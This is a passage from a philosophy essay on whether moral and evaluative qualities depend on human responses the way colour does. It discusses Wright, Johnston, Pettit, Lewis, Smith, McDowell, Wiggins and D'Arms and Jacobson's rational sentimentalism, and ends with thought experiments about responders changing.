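Wright tested moral concepts with the example judgement that Jones's remark was culpably insensitive. The judge must examine Jones's motives and the consequences Jones could have foreseen, make no mistakes of logic or non-moral fact, take account of every morally relevant consideration, and pay full attention. The judge must also be a morally suitable person, with the right principles, intuitions or sentiments.

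This last requirement fails two of the tests. We cannot say who has the right moral sentiments without relying on facts about what is right, which the judgements were supposed to settle. The requirement also comes close to guaranteeing a correct verdict. The phrase "morally relevant" raises a similar problem, since someone has to decide which considerations count. Colour does not have this problem, as the case of jaundice showed. Wright concludes that whether someone is in a good position to make a moral judgement is partly, and "irreducibly, a moral question".

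We could drop the moral requirement and ask only for judges who are statistically normal, well informed, logical and attentive. The description is then closer to substantial, but the equation is no longer a priori, because we can coherently suppose that most people in some society approve of slavery after careful thought and are wrong. So the equation for "good" is a priori only if we describe the judges in moral terms, and then it is not substantial.

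Wright's treatment of intention suggests a solution. If I am attentive and understand the concept, I intend to go shopping if and only if I judge that I do, unless I am deceiving myself. "Unless I am deceiving myself" looks like another "whatever it takes" condition. Wright removes it by arguing that we may presume people are not deceiving themselves unless there is evidence that they are, such as actions that conflict with their stated intentions. The shortened equation has exceptions, but it is a priori reasonable to believe it in any particular case.

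Even if we could likewise presume that people are morally suitable judges until we have evidence that they are not, we would again need moral facts to assess them, because the evidence would often be that they approve of something bad. *Primary qualities, secondary qualities and the truth about intention* (Miller 2009) also argues that Wright's defence of the view that intentions depend on our judgements would make shape depend on them too. If so, Wright's method would provide poor evidence that goodness depends on our judgements.

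Primary qualities such as shape, size and motion affect one another and affect us in many ways, and we can begin to explain how evolution gave us eyes that detect them. Wright could see no comparable explanation of how we detect moral value. He therefore thought that moral qualities are neither primary nor secondary, and that the comparison encourages "a misconceived confidence in the objectivity of morals".

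His argument works well against anyone who tries to define "good" by the judgements of people described in wholly non-moral terms. It is weaker against someone who openly includes a moral or evaluative word in the equation. Koons (2003) calls equations that contain the word "merits" non-reductive, because they do not try to explain value in value-free terms. Someone who proposes such an equation is not committed to meeting Wright's requirement.

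### Harmless and vicious circles

The equation for "red" is also circular, since "red" appears on both sides, but this kind of circularity can be harmless because an equation can show how two concepts are connected without defining either in terms of the other. Yates also describes a way to remove the circularity, following an idea of Christopher Peacocke's. We can give the experience we have when we look at ripe tomatoes its own name, say red′. Something is then red if and only if it is disposed to cause red′ experiences in normal people in normal conditions.

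Yates compares two equations for "good". On the first, a thing is good if and only if certain people would approve of it in certain conditions. This is not circular as long as we can explain approval without using "good". On the second, a thing is good if and only if these people would judge that it is good. This is circular as an account of the concept, because it uses "good" to describe what the people think. But their thinking this is a psychological fact, so goodness itself could still be the disposition to make them think it.

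Yates nevertheless thinks that an equation of the second kind is probably not a priori. The concept of goodness cannot be the concept of a disposition to make people judge things good, because we would already need the concept of goodness to understand the definition. If Yates is right, even harmless circularity creates a problem for the a priori test, which was supposed to reveal which concepts are response-dependent.

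A theory of belief gives a clearer case of vicious circularity. On this theory, you believe that it is raining if and only if a suitable interpreter would attribute that belief to you. The interpreter's attribution is a belief, so the theory explains what anyone believes in terms of what an interpreter would believe. Paul Boghossian, whom Speaks quotes, thinks that judgements can constitute facts about what is chic or fashionable, but not facts about what we think, because a judgement already has content.

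Johnston made a related objection to Wright's whole approach. My judgement that a tomato is red cannot help to fix what "red" applies to unless the judgement already means something, and if it does, what "red" applies to seems to be fixed already. Speaks gives two possible replies. We can use a response that does not involve the concept, such as a sensation or a feeling, or we can say that the facts and our judgements depend on each other, with neither coming first. The first reply suits red and amusing better than good, because Wright thought feelings could not play this role in ethics and moved to judgements for that reason.

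It matters a lot where the repeated word appears. In "looks red" and "judges that it is good", the word helps describe a response. But in "people with the right moral sentiments", the responders are selected by moral facts, so the equation assumes some of what it was supposed to settle.

### Three accounts of what responses do

Johnston, Wright and Pettit all connect "red" to our responses, but they explain the connection differently.

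Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989 for concepts tied to concepts of our responses in specified conditions. On the account he explored, the concept of red is the concept of a disposition to look red, so redness is that disposition. This explains why the basic equation is a priori. It also means redness could not turn out to be anything else, such as a type of reflectance.

On Wright's account, our best judgements determine which things are red. He therefore cannot allow that those judgements might be wrong about which things are red, though he does not have to identify redness with a disposition.

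In *Response-Dependence Theories* (Pettit 2005), Pettit distinguishes a concept from what it refers to. He argues that our responses explain why "red" names a particular property, even though that property may have nothing to do with us. We first learn to apply the word to things that look red. When we disagree with other people, or with our own earlier judgements, we look for something that has interfered, such as coloured light or an eye disease, and discount judgements made under its influence. The favourable conditions are those left after we discount the ones that hinder agreement. If a single objective property causes how things look in these conditions, "red" refers to that property, which may be a certain profile of reflectances.

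Of the three accounts, therefore, only Pettit's lets a concept depend on our responses while its referent does not. Anyone who knows how people use the word can still know the equation a priori, though most speakers have never thought about it. Value concepts might work the same way. Children might learn "cruel" from acts that horrify them, and later learn to discount horror that comes from squeamishness or dislike of the person involved. The word might then refer to a feature such as taking pleasure in someone's pain, which an act could have even if it horrified nobody.

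Pettit's account faces two problems. First, Hossein Khani notes that Frank Jackson and Pettit do not guarantee that people will converge on a single property. If people do not converge, the word may not refer to anything. Second, the account may apply to every concept we learn from examples rather than from a definition. If "water" is response-dependent in this sense, as Pettit thinks, then showing that "good" is too would not show that goodness is more like redness than like water. Yates therefore says that Pettit's theory is not about response-dependence in the traditional sense.

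### The missing-explanation argument

Johnston came to think that few of our ordinary concepts are concepts of dispositions to affect us. His main reason was the missing-explanation argument. In the version Yates gives, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose it is a priori and necessary that a thing is red if and only if it is disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions.
2. Some things are disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions because they are red. Red is a quality we sense, so its presence must explain how things look.
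3. If two statements are equivalent, a priori and necessarily, we can swap one for the other after "because" in a true empirical explanation without producing a statement that is a priori false.
4. If we make the swap in the second premise, we get: some things are disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions because they are disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions.
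5. That statement is a priori false, because nothing explains itself in this way. So the supposition in the first step is false.

If the argument works, it shows that the ordinary concept of red is not the concept of a disposition to look red. Redness itself could still be that disposition, and we might discover that it is, just as people discovered that water is H2O. The argument also does not affect every response-dependent concept. Speaks suggests that "nauseating" is unaffected, because "it nauseated her because it was nauseating" does not seem to be a real causal explanation.

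Peter Menzies and Pettit reply that the question "why is this disposed to look red?" has two meanings. It can mean "why does this have the disposition?", and the answer might be the pigment in the thing's skin. It can also mean "why does the disposition manifest itself?", or why the thing looks red on this occasion. They argue that if red is a quality we sense, redness only has to explain why things look red. After the swap, the explanation becomes "the tomato looks red because it is disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions", which is not very informative but is not a priori false.

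Johnston answered in 1998 that redness must also explain why things have the disposition to look red. It is not clear that ordinary thought requires this. When we say that a wall looks red because it is red, we usually mean to rule out other explanations, such as a red lamp shining on a white wall. The reading that Menzies and Pettit prefer rules out the lamp, because a white wall is not disposed to look red in normal light. Their reply therefore seems to block Johnston's original argument.

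Alexander Miller instead questions the third premise. *Objectivity Disfigured* (Miller 1995) sets out how Johnston's argument applies to several views. As Yates reports it, Miller's reply is that the swap seems safe only if the two sides of the equation have the same content, which most defenders of response-dependence do not claim. Yates answers that the equation would probably not be a priori without sameness of content, so Miller cannot reject sameness of content and still hold that the equation is a priori. But on Pettit's account, an equation can be a priori for a different reason, which is that the way we use the word "red" ensures it. Yates's answer therefore has force against Johnston's dispositional account, but much less against Pettit's.

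Darren Bradley (2011), in *Functionalist response-dependence avoids missing explanations*, accepts that Johnston's argument succeeds against the usual formulation of response-dependence. He proposes a change like the one from behaviourism to functionalism in the philosophy of mind. Behaviourists treated pain as a disposition to wince and groan, while functionalists treat it as an inner state whose causal role includes producing the wincing and groaning. The analogy suggests that we should think of redness in terms of whatever makes things look red, rather than as a bare tendency to look red.

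This change would help with a difficulty that Menzies and Pettit's reply does not resolve. "It looks red because it is disposed to look red" may make sense but be false, because dispositions may not cause their own manifestations. Hume held that a cause and its effect must be distinct. But if something has the disposition and the conditions are right, perhaps it has to look red, in which case the disposition and the look are not distinct enough for one to cause the other. Yates thinks this is a serious problem for anyone who identifies colours or values with dispositions. Pettit avoids it because a reflectance can cause a tomato to look red in the ordinary physical way.

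The missing-explanation argument therefore gives some reason to doubt that redness is nothing more than a disposition to look red, but it does not show that "red" is independent of our responses. Pettit's account is less vulnerable to this objection than Johnston's.

Miller notes that the argument would also apply to Euthyphro, and to McDowell's comparison of values with colours. If being pious is just being loved by the gods, then "the gods love it because it is pious" becomes "the gods love it because they love it". Similarly, if cruelty were only a power to horrify us, "the act horrified us because it was cruel" would mean little more than that the act was apt to horrify people. But McDowell said that a cruel act merits horror, and "it horrified us because it merited horror" is more informative. That explanation is false, for example, of a harmless spider that horrifies someone with a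 phobia.

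## Theories of value built on the colour model, and the difference merit makes

A harmless spider can horrify someone without meriting horror, and a thing can merit a response that someone fails to have. Suppose a large dog has bitten two visitors without warning. The neighbours cross the street to avoid it, but its owner, who raised it from a puppy, isn't at all afraid of it. Most of us would say that the dog is fearsome and that its owner should be more wary. Anyone who models value on colour has to explain why that verdict is right, and theorists do this by filling the slots of the basic equation in different ways.

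The simplest theory has the same form as the equation for "red": a thing is fearsome if and only if it frightens normal people in normal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* calls this kind of theory dispositionalism and contrasts it with robust realism, the view that values are as independent of our responses as a tennis ball's roundness. For a dispositionalist, the dog is fearsome because it frightens most people, and its owner is an exception, like a colour-blind person looking at a tomato. This answer is right, but the reason for it is poor, because on this theory a small, fluffy dog that charmed nearly everyone would not be fearsome, however often it bit people.

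### What we would want to want

Lewis (1999) offered a more careful version in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989. On his account, the values are all and only those things of the right kind that we would tend to value if conditions were ideal. He pointed out that this schema leaves five questions open: what valuing is, what kinds of thing can be values, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equation is a necessary truth.

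Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it. He did not equate valuing with plain desire, because an addict may crave a drug while wishing not to, and we would not say that the addict values it. The ideal conditions in his theory are those of the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance, in which we vividly and thoroughly imagine what it would be like for the thing to come about. Lewis left the scope of "we" flexible, so someone who calls a thing valuable may begin by speaking for all humanity and, if that claim fails, fall back on a smaller group of like-minded people.

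Since desires are about how things might go, Lewis's theory applies to the owner's keeping her distance from the dog rather than to the dog itself. She has no desire to keep her distance now, but perhaps she has never fully imagined the dog turning on a visiting child. If she would wish to be warier once she had, then keeping her distance is valuable, and her present calm is no evidence against this. The theory also explains the spider case well. Someone with a phobia wants to get away from the spider but wishes they didn't want to, so they do not value getting away.

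Lewis called his theory naturalistic because it reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology. He also called it subjective, though he thought our beliefs about value could be false, since a person can be wrong about what she would want to want. He conceded that the theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different.

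The conditions he chose are also open to doubt. Anyone who vividly imagines a plane crash may wish to be warier of flying, although flying is safe. Full acquaintance presumably includes imagining the uneventful flights, but we cannot learn how likely an outcome is by imagining it. Fear depends on likelihood, so the owner needs accurate beliefs about the dog as well as a good imagination.

### What we would want if fully rational

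Michael Smith's version gives beliefs and reasoning a larger role. His contribution to *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a symposium with Lewis and Johnston, begins with three claims that are each plausible but seem to conflict. A moral judgement expresses a belief, making such a judgement gives a person some motivation to act, and motivation requires desire. If all three are true, certain beliefs necessarily bring desires with them, yet believing something about the world seems to be distinct from wanting to do something about it.

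A dispositional theory might remove the conflict. If the owner's belief that it is right to muzzle the dog is already a belief about what she would want in suitable conditions, its effect on what she wants now is less surprising. But Smith cites the philosopher Michael Stocker's observation that tiredness, illness or despair can leave people with no desire to do what they still think is good. Smith counts this as a failure of rationality, so he claims that people who judge an act desirable either have some motivation to do it or are irrational.

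Jaffro (2015), in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, sets out the equation from Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994). Roughly, an act is right in certain circumstances if and only if we would want ourselves to do it in those circumstances if we were fully rational. Full rationality involves desires that are "maximally coherent and unified". A fully rational version of the dog's owner would take account of the bites and notice that her wish to have visitors conflicts with her wish to let the dog roam.

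The owner's fully rational self might also be so alert and skilful that she could control the dog without a muzzle. But Smith distinguishes the world in which the fully rational self has desires from the world those desires are about. He introduced the distinction to deal with depression, where a person's rational self would want them to do what is best given that they are depressed. Similarly, the owner's rational self would want the actual owner, who is fond of the dog and easily distracted, to use a muzzle.

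If full rationality includes only true beliefs and coherent desires, a fully rational owner who cares nothing for her visitors may not want to muzzle the dog. Smith expected fully rational people to converge on the same desires, but it is hard to see why they must if they start from very different ones. If full rationality also includes moral concern, then, as Jaffro objects, the theory implies only that we would have moral motives if we were moral.

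Jaffro's example is a man who hates his neighbour's garden dwarfs and wonders whether to say so. Suppose fully rational people would want him to keep quiet. They might think the neighbour has a right to decorate his own garden, that the remark would hurt him, or that one complaint would lead to others. These considerations settle what the man should do, and we must weigh them before we can work out what a rational person would want. Jaffro concludes that imagining a more rational self is a useful form of self-criticism, but that moral reasons do not depend on that self's responses. This seems right unless Smith can describe full rationality without relying on moral judgements. Wright found the same problem in describing suitable moral judges.

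Neither Lewis's theory nor Smith's depends on a close resemblance between value and colour. Smith wrote that Lewis was right not to rest the case for a dispositional theory on one. Both philosophers use the form of the basic equation but replace sensations with desires. McDowell and the British philosopher David Wiggins took the comparison with colour experience more seriously and came to reject the idea that we can explain value by starting from psychology.

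### Feeling and value together

McDowell and Wiggins hold a sensibility theory, on which we can understand values and the feelings that respond to them only together. Wiggins said that the funny and our amusement are "made for one another". We have to mention amusement to explain what is funny, but to distinguish amusement from a tendency to make a certain noise, we have to say that it is a response to what is funny.

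Wiggins thought that a feeling and our perception of its object improve each other over time. In a remark McCauley quotes, he says that "Finer perceptions can both intensify and refine responses", and that stronger responses sharpen perception in turn. Children who are afraid of dogs, for example, may at first fear only the ones that bark. Later they learn that a silent, stiff dog can be more dangerous, and begin to fear stiffness. Once they fear it, they notice it sooner and become better at telling which dogs to avoid. By then, both their fear and what they mean by "fearsome" have changed.

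On this view, the owner's affection has dulled a sensitivity that she would otherwise have. She should consult someone who understands dogs and can point out what she has stopped noticing. The neighbours do not prove her wrong by outnumbering her. For moral matters, McDowell gave this role of guide to the virtuous person. He held that anyone who sees a situation just as a virtuous person does must also see a reason to act as virtue requires. If the owner saw her dog as such a person would, she would see a reason to keep it on a lead.

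This account describes the owner's failing better than Lewis or Smith did, because people who love a dangerous animal often know all the facts and still do not take them to heart. But it explains less, because it attributes her failing to a lack of the right sensitivity, and the right sensitivity is the one that responds to what is really fearsome.

### Elicited and merited responses

McDowell calls a right response "merited". He used the word in 1985 to distinguish values from colours, and he defended the distinction again in *Response to Dan López de Sa* (McDowell 2006). He wrote there that we explain a colour by a disposition to bring about certain responses, whereas a value is linked to responses that are "not merely elicited but merited".

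He gave two reasons for the distinction. One comes from Mackie's description of an objective value as having "to-be-pursuedness" built into it. Something to be pursued is something that someone should pursue, so the motivation in dispute is rational. A value moves people because they recognise that it gives them a reason, not just by affecting them somehow. A drug in the water supply that made everybody crave gravel would not make gravel valuable.

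The other reason is that our thinking about value is "a work in progress". McDowell said that a theory must not imply that we already have everything straight. If value were simply whatever people like us now approve of in normal conditions, we could make mistakes in abnormal conditions, but we could not discover that our normal approval had been misplaced all along. People seem to have discovered this about slavery and cruelty to animals. By contrast, if everyone with normal sight sees a tomato as red in daylight, it makes little sense to say that they ought to see it as green.

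The difference appears when we write the equations side by side:

- A thing is red if and only if it would look red to us in normal light.
- A thing is fearsome if and only if it merits fear from us.

Under the equation for "red", we could test whether a tomato is red by showing it to people. A survey could not test whether the dog merits fear, because it would only reveal how many people are afraid of it. To say that the dog merits fear is to say that fear is the right response to it, or that there is good reason to fear it. "Merits" is therefore an evaluative word, so the equation explains one evaluative word by using another.

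Philosophers call equations of this kind fitting attitude theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these theories claim both that values depend partly on human responses and that we can understand values in terms of what we have reason to feel. Lewis accepts only the first claim. Wiggins's own equation avoids choosing between the two approaches. He describes a good thing as one that "calls forth or makes appropriate" a sentiment of approval, meaning that it either elicits the sentiment or merits it.

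A fitting attitude theorist also has to say which reasons show that a thing merits a response. Suppose that the dog attacks only people who show fear. Everyone then has an excellent reason not to be afraid of it, but the same fact makes the dog more fearsome. Or suppose that a rich uncle promises the owner a fortune if she becomes afraid of a goldfish. She has a good reason to fear the goldfish, but it is not fearsome. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason problem. The theorist has to separate reasons that bear on whether a thing is fearsome from reasons that bear on whether fear would be useful or admirable, which is hard to do. If the only way to separate them is to ask which ones show that the thing is fearsome, "merits fear" adds nothing to "fearsome".

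### Whether the circle is informative

McDowell and Wiggins admitted that their sensibility theories are circular but denied that this is a fault. *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* describes such theories as overtly circular, and the question is whether they are still informative.

These equations might explain how we find out about value. *Values and Emotions* argues that the circularity is not vicious if we take the equation to be about our knowledge. On this reading, we have to rely on our feelings to know whether something is shameful or admirable, just as we have to look at a thing to learn its colour. This is convincing for jokes, because nobody could discover that a joke was funny by studying its grammar. It is less convincing for a dangerous dog, since a visitor who felt no fear could read the record of its bites and conclude that people should fear it.

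The equation might also show what different values have in common, the question Prinz raised about wrong acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that pleasure, beauty, friendship and knowledge may all be things that creatures like us have reason to desire or admire. Lone but rational wolves, by contrast, would have no use for the friendship of other wolves and no reason to admire loyalty among them. In the same way, we can explain "funny", "shameful" and "fearsome" with three different feelings and the single idea of merit, which is a gain because it replaces many evaluative ideas with one.

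Defining value through feelings helps only if we can identify the feelings without using the value words again. W. D. Ross argued in 1939 that we cannot do this for admiration, because to admire something is partly to think that it is good. "Good" would then mean "worthy of being thought good". A. C. Ewing replied that admiration is an emotion, or a state of mind with an emotional tinge. This does not answer Ross, who had already granted that admiration is partly an emotion and was objecting to the definition because of the thought that comes with it.

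Ross's objection has less force against fear. Many people who are afraid of flying know that planes are safer than cars, so they can be afraid without believing they are in danger. Deonna and Teroni hold that fear of a dog still contains an evaluation of the dog as a threat, which can be correct or incorrect. But a rabbit can presumably be afraid of a dog without having any concept of the fearsome, and we can recognise its fear by the way it freezes or runs. Approval is harder to recognise from behaviour, because it is not clear what would distinguish approving of a tax reform from merely liking it, apart from the thought that the reform is good. The circle is therefore fairly informative about "fearsome" and "funny", but much less informative about "good".

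Even an informative equation would not show that value depends on us. A robust realist can side with Socrates against Euthyphro and say that it is fitting to approve of good things because they are already good. To show that value is like colour, McDowell and Wiggins need the further claim that nobody could understand what goodness is without sharing, or at least grasping, the corresponding feelings.

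### Reasons and arguments

The owner and her neighbour could agree that a fearsome dog is one that merits fear and still disagree about whether this dog does. The neighbour would mention the bites, and the owner might reply that both visitors had teased the dog. If the neighbour shows that they hadn't, the owner ought to change her mind, and in time her feelings may change too.

Colour differs from moral value in how far we can revise our responses. *Seeing Color, Seeing Emotion, Seeing Moral Value*, an article in the *Journal of Value Inquiry*, quotes Andrew Fisher and Simon Kirchin on this contrast. We can't help seeing a red patch as red, and we can't decide to respond differently in future. But when an act strikes us as cruel, we can ask whether that response was justified, and if we find no good justification, we can change our judgement and gradually retrain our reaction. In a dispute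 about colour, once people have corrected for distortions such as orange lamps and jaundice, they can only argue about how the thing looks.

Arguments about whether something is funny are an intermediate case. Wiggins said that people who disagree about a joke can draw on "a whole wealth of considerations and explanations". Someone might explain that the joke depends on a pun or is a lazy copy of a better one. These explanations can make a joke seem funnier or feebler, but they rarely make someone laugh who otherwise wouldn't have.

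Reasons do not always end disputes about value, but McDowell denied that this is a threat to truth. He argued that some people may be unable to appreciate a good argument, and that they may not be to blame for this. His point is correct, and it shows that lasting disagreement alone does not establish relativism. But people on both sides of a dispute can describe their opponents in this way. McDowell provides no independent way to distinguish a good argument that an opponent cannot appreciate from one that persuades only people who already share the arguer's feelings.

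*The Primacy of the Passions* draws a more radical conclusion from the role of reflection. It argues that value consists in the order that reflection and deliberation impose on desire, and that we do not perceive value as we perceive the empirical world. If so, the owner who thinks hard about her dog is working out which of her desires can survive together, not looking more closely at a property the dog already had. That brings value closer to Smith's fully rational agent than to anything in colour vision. It also implies that an owner whose desires are coherent, but who cares nothing for her visitors, has made no mistake.

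Defenders of the colour model can accept that reasons bear on values. This follows from McDowell's distinction, since a response can be merited or unmerited only if reasons could support or undermine it. If they accept this, they can use colour to help explain how a property could depend on our sensibility and still be there for us to notice, but not how we justify evaluative judgements, because we do not justify colour judgements in that way.

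### Millgram's paintbrush

Elijah Millgram makes another objection in a short poem, *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint*. He observes that there is always some distance between a coloured thing and the person who sees it, so someone can cover the thing with paint. The change lasts, and because colour depends on how a thing affects viewers, a red thing painted green is now green. If values were secondary qualities, anyone with "a very high-tech form of paintbrush" could in principle turn evil deeds and evil men good. Nobody thinks this is possible, so values are not secondary qualities.

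The objection works well against the simplest dispositional theory. If someone bred the dog's descendants to look like lambs without making them gentler, the dogs would have a lasting power to charm people that didn't depend on unusual lighting, but they would be as fearsome as before. Fearsomeness depends on what a dog is likely to do, whereas the colour of an ordinary object depends on its surface, so changing the surface alone can change the colour.

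The objection is much weaker against McDowell. Changing how the dogs look would change the response they elicit but not the response they merit. Likewise, a massacre does not merit cheering just because a propagandist has persuaded a whole country to cheer it. Millgram's argument therefore gives a good reason to include merit in the equation.

The colour model also applies to some values much better than to others. A coat of paint can make an ugly wall beautiful in the same way that it makes a red wall green. Values that lie in how a thing looks, sounds or tastes are closer to secondary qualities in this respect than courage and cruelty are.

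### Seeing that someone is sad

*Seeing Color, Seeing Emotion, Seeing Moral Value* argues that people who think we can perceive moral value should use emotion rather than colour as their model. We can often see that another person is sad, and seeing sadness has the features that made colour attractive as a model. We see the sadness directly rather than infer it from evidence, and it is there whether or not we notice it, so we can be wrong about it.

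Seeing emotion resembles seeing value in several further ways that seeing colour does not. The article borrows the idea of aspect perception from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who discussed pictures that we can see as either a duck or a rabbit. It makes no sense to tell someone to try to see a white table as black. But if a friend mistakes tears of happiness for tears of sadness, we can ask them to look again and try to see the face as happy, and they may succeed or fail. The friend still can't simply choose what to see, because the person crying really is happy or sad.

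Learning to recognise kindness or injustice also resembles learning to recognise other people's feelings, because both take much longer than learning the colours. Most children learn the colours quickly, and nobody expects adults to keep working on them. We call people wise or mature if they are exceptionally good at recognising feelings, or at recognising kindness and injustice, but not if they are exceptionally good at telling shades apart.

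These are good reasons to prefer emotion as a model of how we perceive value, but it is a worse model than colour of what value is. A man crying alone is sad even if no other creature could recognise sadness. His sadness depends on his own mind, not on the sensibility of anyone who might look at him. McDowell and Wiggins used colour because they wanted a property that belongs to the thing we perceive and yet involves the sensibility of those who perceive it. Another person's sadness lacks that combination, so it cannot show how value could have it.

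### Rational sentimentalism

In their 2023 book *Rational Sentimentalism*, Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson defend the most developed recent theory of merited feelings. As Olson (2023) explains in a review of the book, they think philosophers have concentrated on right and wrong and neglected values that matter at least as much to most people, such as the funny, the disgusting and the fearsome. On their view, a thing is funny if amusement is a fitting response to it, whether or not it amuses anyone.

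D'Arms and Jacobson try to avoid Ross's circle by describing emotions without using value concepts. They list thirteen natural emotions, including amusement, anger, disgust, envy, fear, guilt and shame, which they believe all human cultures share. They identify many of these emotions by what each motivates people to do. The goal of fear, for example, is to avoid a threat, which frightened people try to do by fleeing, freezing, or kicking and shouting. Olson notes that this method does not work for every emotion on the list, and D'Arms and Jacobson concede that it is hard to find a goal for joy or sorrow.

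They separate fit from morality more sharply than McDowell did. A racist joke may be funny, so that amusement fits it, even though there are moral reasons not to be amused. Someone who infers that it isn't funny because laughing would be wrong commits what they call the moralistic fallacy. A virtuous person's feelings are therefore no guide to what is fitting. Guilt does not fit a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own, but we admire him for feeling it. The dog's owner might be the opposite case. If her calm keeps the dog quiet, we may be glad that she isn't afraid, but fear would still fit.

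D'Arms and Jacobson do not extend the theory to moral wrongness. Their example is Agamemnon, the Greek king who sacrificed his daughter Iphigenia so that his fleet would succeed at Troy. Even if he did what he morally ought to have done, they argue, guilt was fitting because he had betrayed her. They conclude that an act can merit guilt without being wrong, so we cannot define wrongness as meriting guilt. Olson replies that the betrayal was wrong in one respect, even if right overall, and that guilt fits it only in that respect. This reply is plausible, and if it succeeds, a fitting attitude theory of wrongness is still possible.

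### Whether human nature can make a feeling fit

D'Arms and Jacobson also have to show that fear, anger and shame are ever fitting. They argue that these emotions express concerns that are deep and wide. A concern is deep if people could not get rid of it, or would lose a great deal by doing so. It is wide if it appears in many different commitments and habits of mind, not only in the emotion itself. For example, human beings care deeply and widely about what other people do to them and why, and D'Arms and Jacobson think this vindicates anger as a source of reasons.

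Olson objects that xenophobia, the tendency to fear or be hostile to strangers, also seems to be deep and wide, but this does not make it fitting. D'Arms and Jacobson allow that critical reflection undermines some universal human tendencies, which then give us no reasons. Olson asks why critical reflection could not also undermine anger and the desire to retaliate. D'Arms and Jacobson need a way to tell which concerns survive reflection, and depth and width do not provide one. Olson adds that the book leaves the nature of fittingness obscure.

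*Philosophical Studies* published an exchange about the book in 2025. In one of the commentaries, *Priorities*, Yao (2024) argues that inferring what people have reason to care about from what they cannot help caring about is a version of the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of deriving a value from a plain fact. People who seriously wonder whether they are right to care about something will seldom find it helpful to hear that they can't stop. Yao also asks what becomes of gratitude, love and hope, which are not on the list of natural emotions. A person wondering whether to give up hope does not need to know whether scientists recognise hope as a psychological kind.

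Yao illustrates the disagreement with an example from the book. Ben is ashamed because his parents were poor immigrants, and Beth tells him he shouldn't be, since he cannot help who his parents are. D'Arms and Jacobson think Beth has given the wrong kind of reason, one that does not bear on whether shame fits. Yao thinks it may be the right kind. Beth may mean that people with good values base their self-respect only on what they are responsible for, and that such people would see Ben's situation accurately and find nothing shameful in it.

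This objection rests on a view Yao takes from McDowell, that nobody can fully understand "shameful" from outside the values and practices that give the word its point. If so, we cannot justify calling things shameful by first describing shame in neutral terms. We can only give a further ethical justification. This explains why the circle never troubled McDowell. A drawback of the view is that people in a society that looks down on immigrants could use their own ethical concepts to justify Ben's shame. Beth would have to criticise those concepts with better ones, and they might not accept that hers were better.

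Yao suggests a more modest reading of D'Arms and Jacobson's argument, on which human nature limits which moral theories people can live by. A morality that forbade all anger would be a poor one if nobody could follow it without severe repression. This constraint is reasonable, but Yao argues that brain science and evolutionary psychology are the wrong evidence for it. We would need to see whether people in societies that have tried to forbid an emotion were able to give it up.

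In *The alchemists*, another contribution to the exchange, Na'aman (2024) compares D'Arms and Jacobson's theory to alchemy. They base certain facts about values and reasons on facts about human sentiments, but also treat those facts about values and reasons as fundamental, meaning that nothing further explains them. Na'aman doubts that they can do both. They face much the same choice as McDowell and Lewis. If sentiments explain why fear fits the dog, the theory is close to dispositionalism, and D'Arms and Jacobson have to show how a fact about sentiments can make a feeling correct. If nothing explains why fear fits, the appeal to human nature does not support the claim that it does.

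Berker (2025), in *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?*, challenges a different part of the theory, D'Arms and Jacobson's claim that nobody can state when fear, pride or amusement fits without referring to human responses. Fear seems to be the easiest case for this challenge. We might say that it fits whatever is likely to cause us serious harm, which makes no mention of fear. De Sousa (2022), in *Who Needs Values When We Have Valuing?*, defends a related view, on which natural properties of things, rather than values, justify our emotional responses. The dog's habit of biting would then be enough to justify fear.

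D'Arms and Jacobson could reply that this formula is incomplete. Driving to work carries some risk of serious harm, but most people would not call it fearsome. It is hard to say how much risk makes something fearsome without considering what human beings can reasonably fear. Pál-Wallin goes further in *Affective Engagement* and argues that an emotion's fit depends on the cares and commitments of the particular person, not on whether the emotion represents its object accurately. The same dog might then merit more fear from a concert pianist, who needs her hands, than from her neighbour.

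It is much harder to define "funny" without mentioning our responses than it is to define "fearsome" that way. If fear only has to fit the likelihood of serious harm, a creature that had never been afraid could learn which dogs were fearsome from records of their bites. Many jokes involve incongruity, but so do many things that are not funny, and we seem to have no way to tell the two apart except by seeing what amuses people with a good sense of humour. "Funny" may therefore depend on our responses more deeply than "fearsome" does.

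## Thought experiments: what happens to value if the responders change

If being funny depends on what amuses people, a joke could stop being funny because people changed, even if its wording stayed the same. Philosophers test response-dependent theories by imagining such changes and asking how we would describe the result.

### Would grass turn red?

In the spectrum inversion thought experiment, ripe tomatoes produce the visual experience that cucumbers actually produce, and vice versa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* traces the idea to Locke. Yates imagines that surgeons make the swap in all normal people overnight. In the morning, post boxes look the way grass looked the day before, and grass looks the way post boxes did, though nobody has altered either.

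On the simplest dispositional theory, a thing is red if and only if it is disposed to cause red′ experiences (the kind we now have when we look at ripe tomatoes) in normal people in normal conditions. After the operation, grass has that disposition and post boxes don't, so the theory implies that grass has turned red and post boxes green. Many philosophers think we should say instead that green things now look red and red things look green. Yates doesn't object to saying that grass has turned red, but the other view has some support. If the surgeons leave the cones alone, any two lights that matched before the operation will still match after it, so much of what we use colour words for, such as sorting tins in a paint shop, would carry on unchanged.

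### When everyone approves of cruelty

On the matching theory of value, a thing is good if and only if it is disposed to win the moral approval of normal people in normal conditions. The theory implies that if everyone came to approve of cruelty to animals overnight, such cruelty would become good. The philosopher Simon Blackburn, whom Yates quotes, thought that this change would not make maltreating animals permissible, and that "it just means that everyone has deteriorated". Thompson (2006), in *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation*, makes the same point about slavery, which would still be immoral even if everyone accepted it. Yates can accept that grass would become red if our colour responses changed in the right way, but is less sure what to say about morals. The animals would suffer as much as before, and it is hard to see how a change in the onlookers could make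 that acceptable.

A dispositional theorist can avoid this result by fixing the responders as we actually are. Philosophers call this rigidifying. It gives two readings of the equation for "good":

- Flexible: x is good in a situation if and only if the people in that situation, as they are there, would approve of x in the conditions that are normal there.
- Rigid: x is good in a situation if and only if we, as we actually are now, would approve of x in the conditions that are actually normal now.

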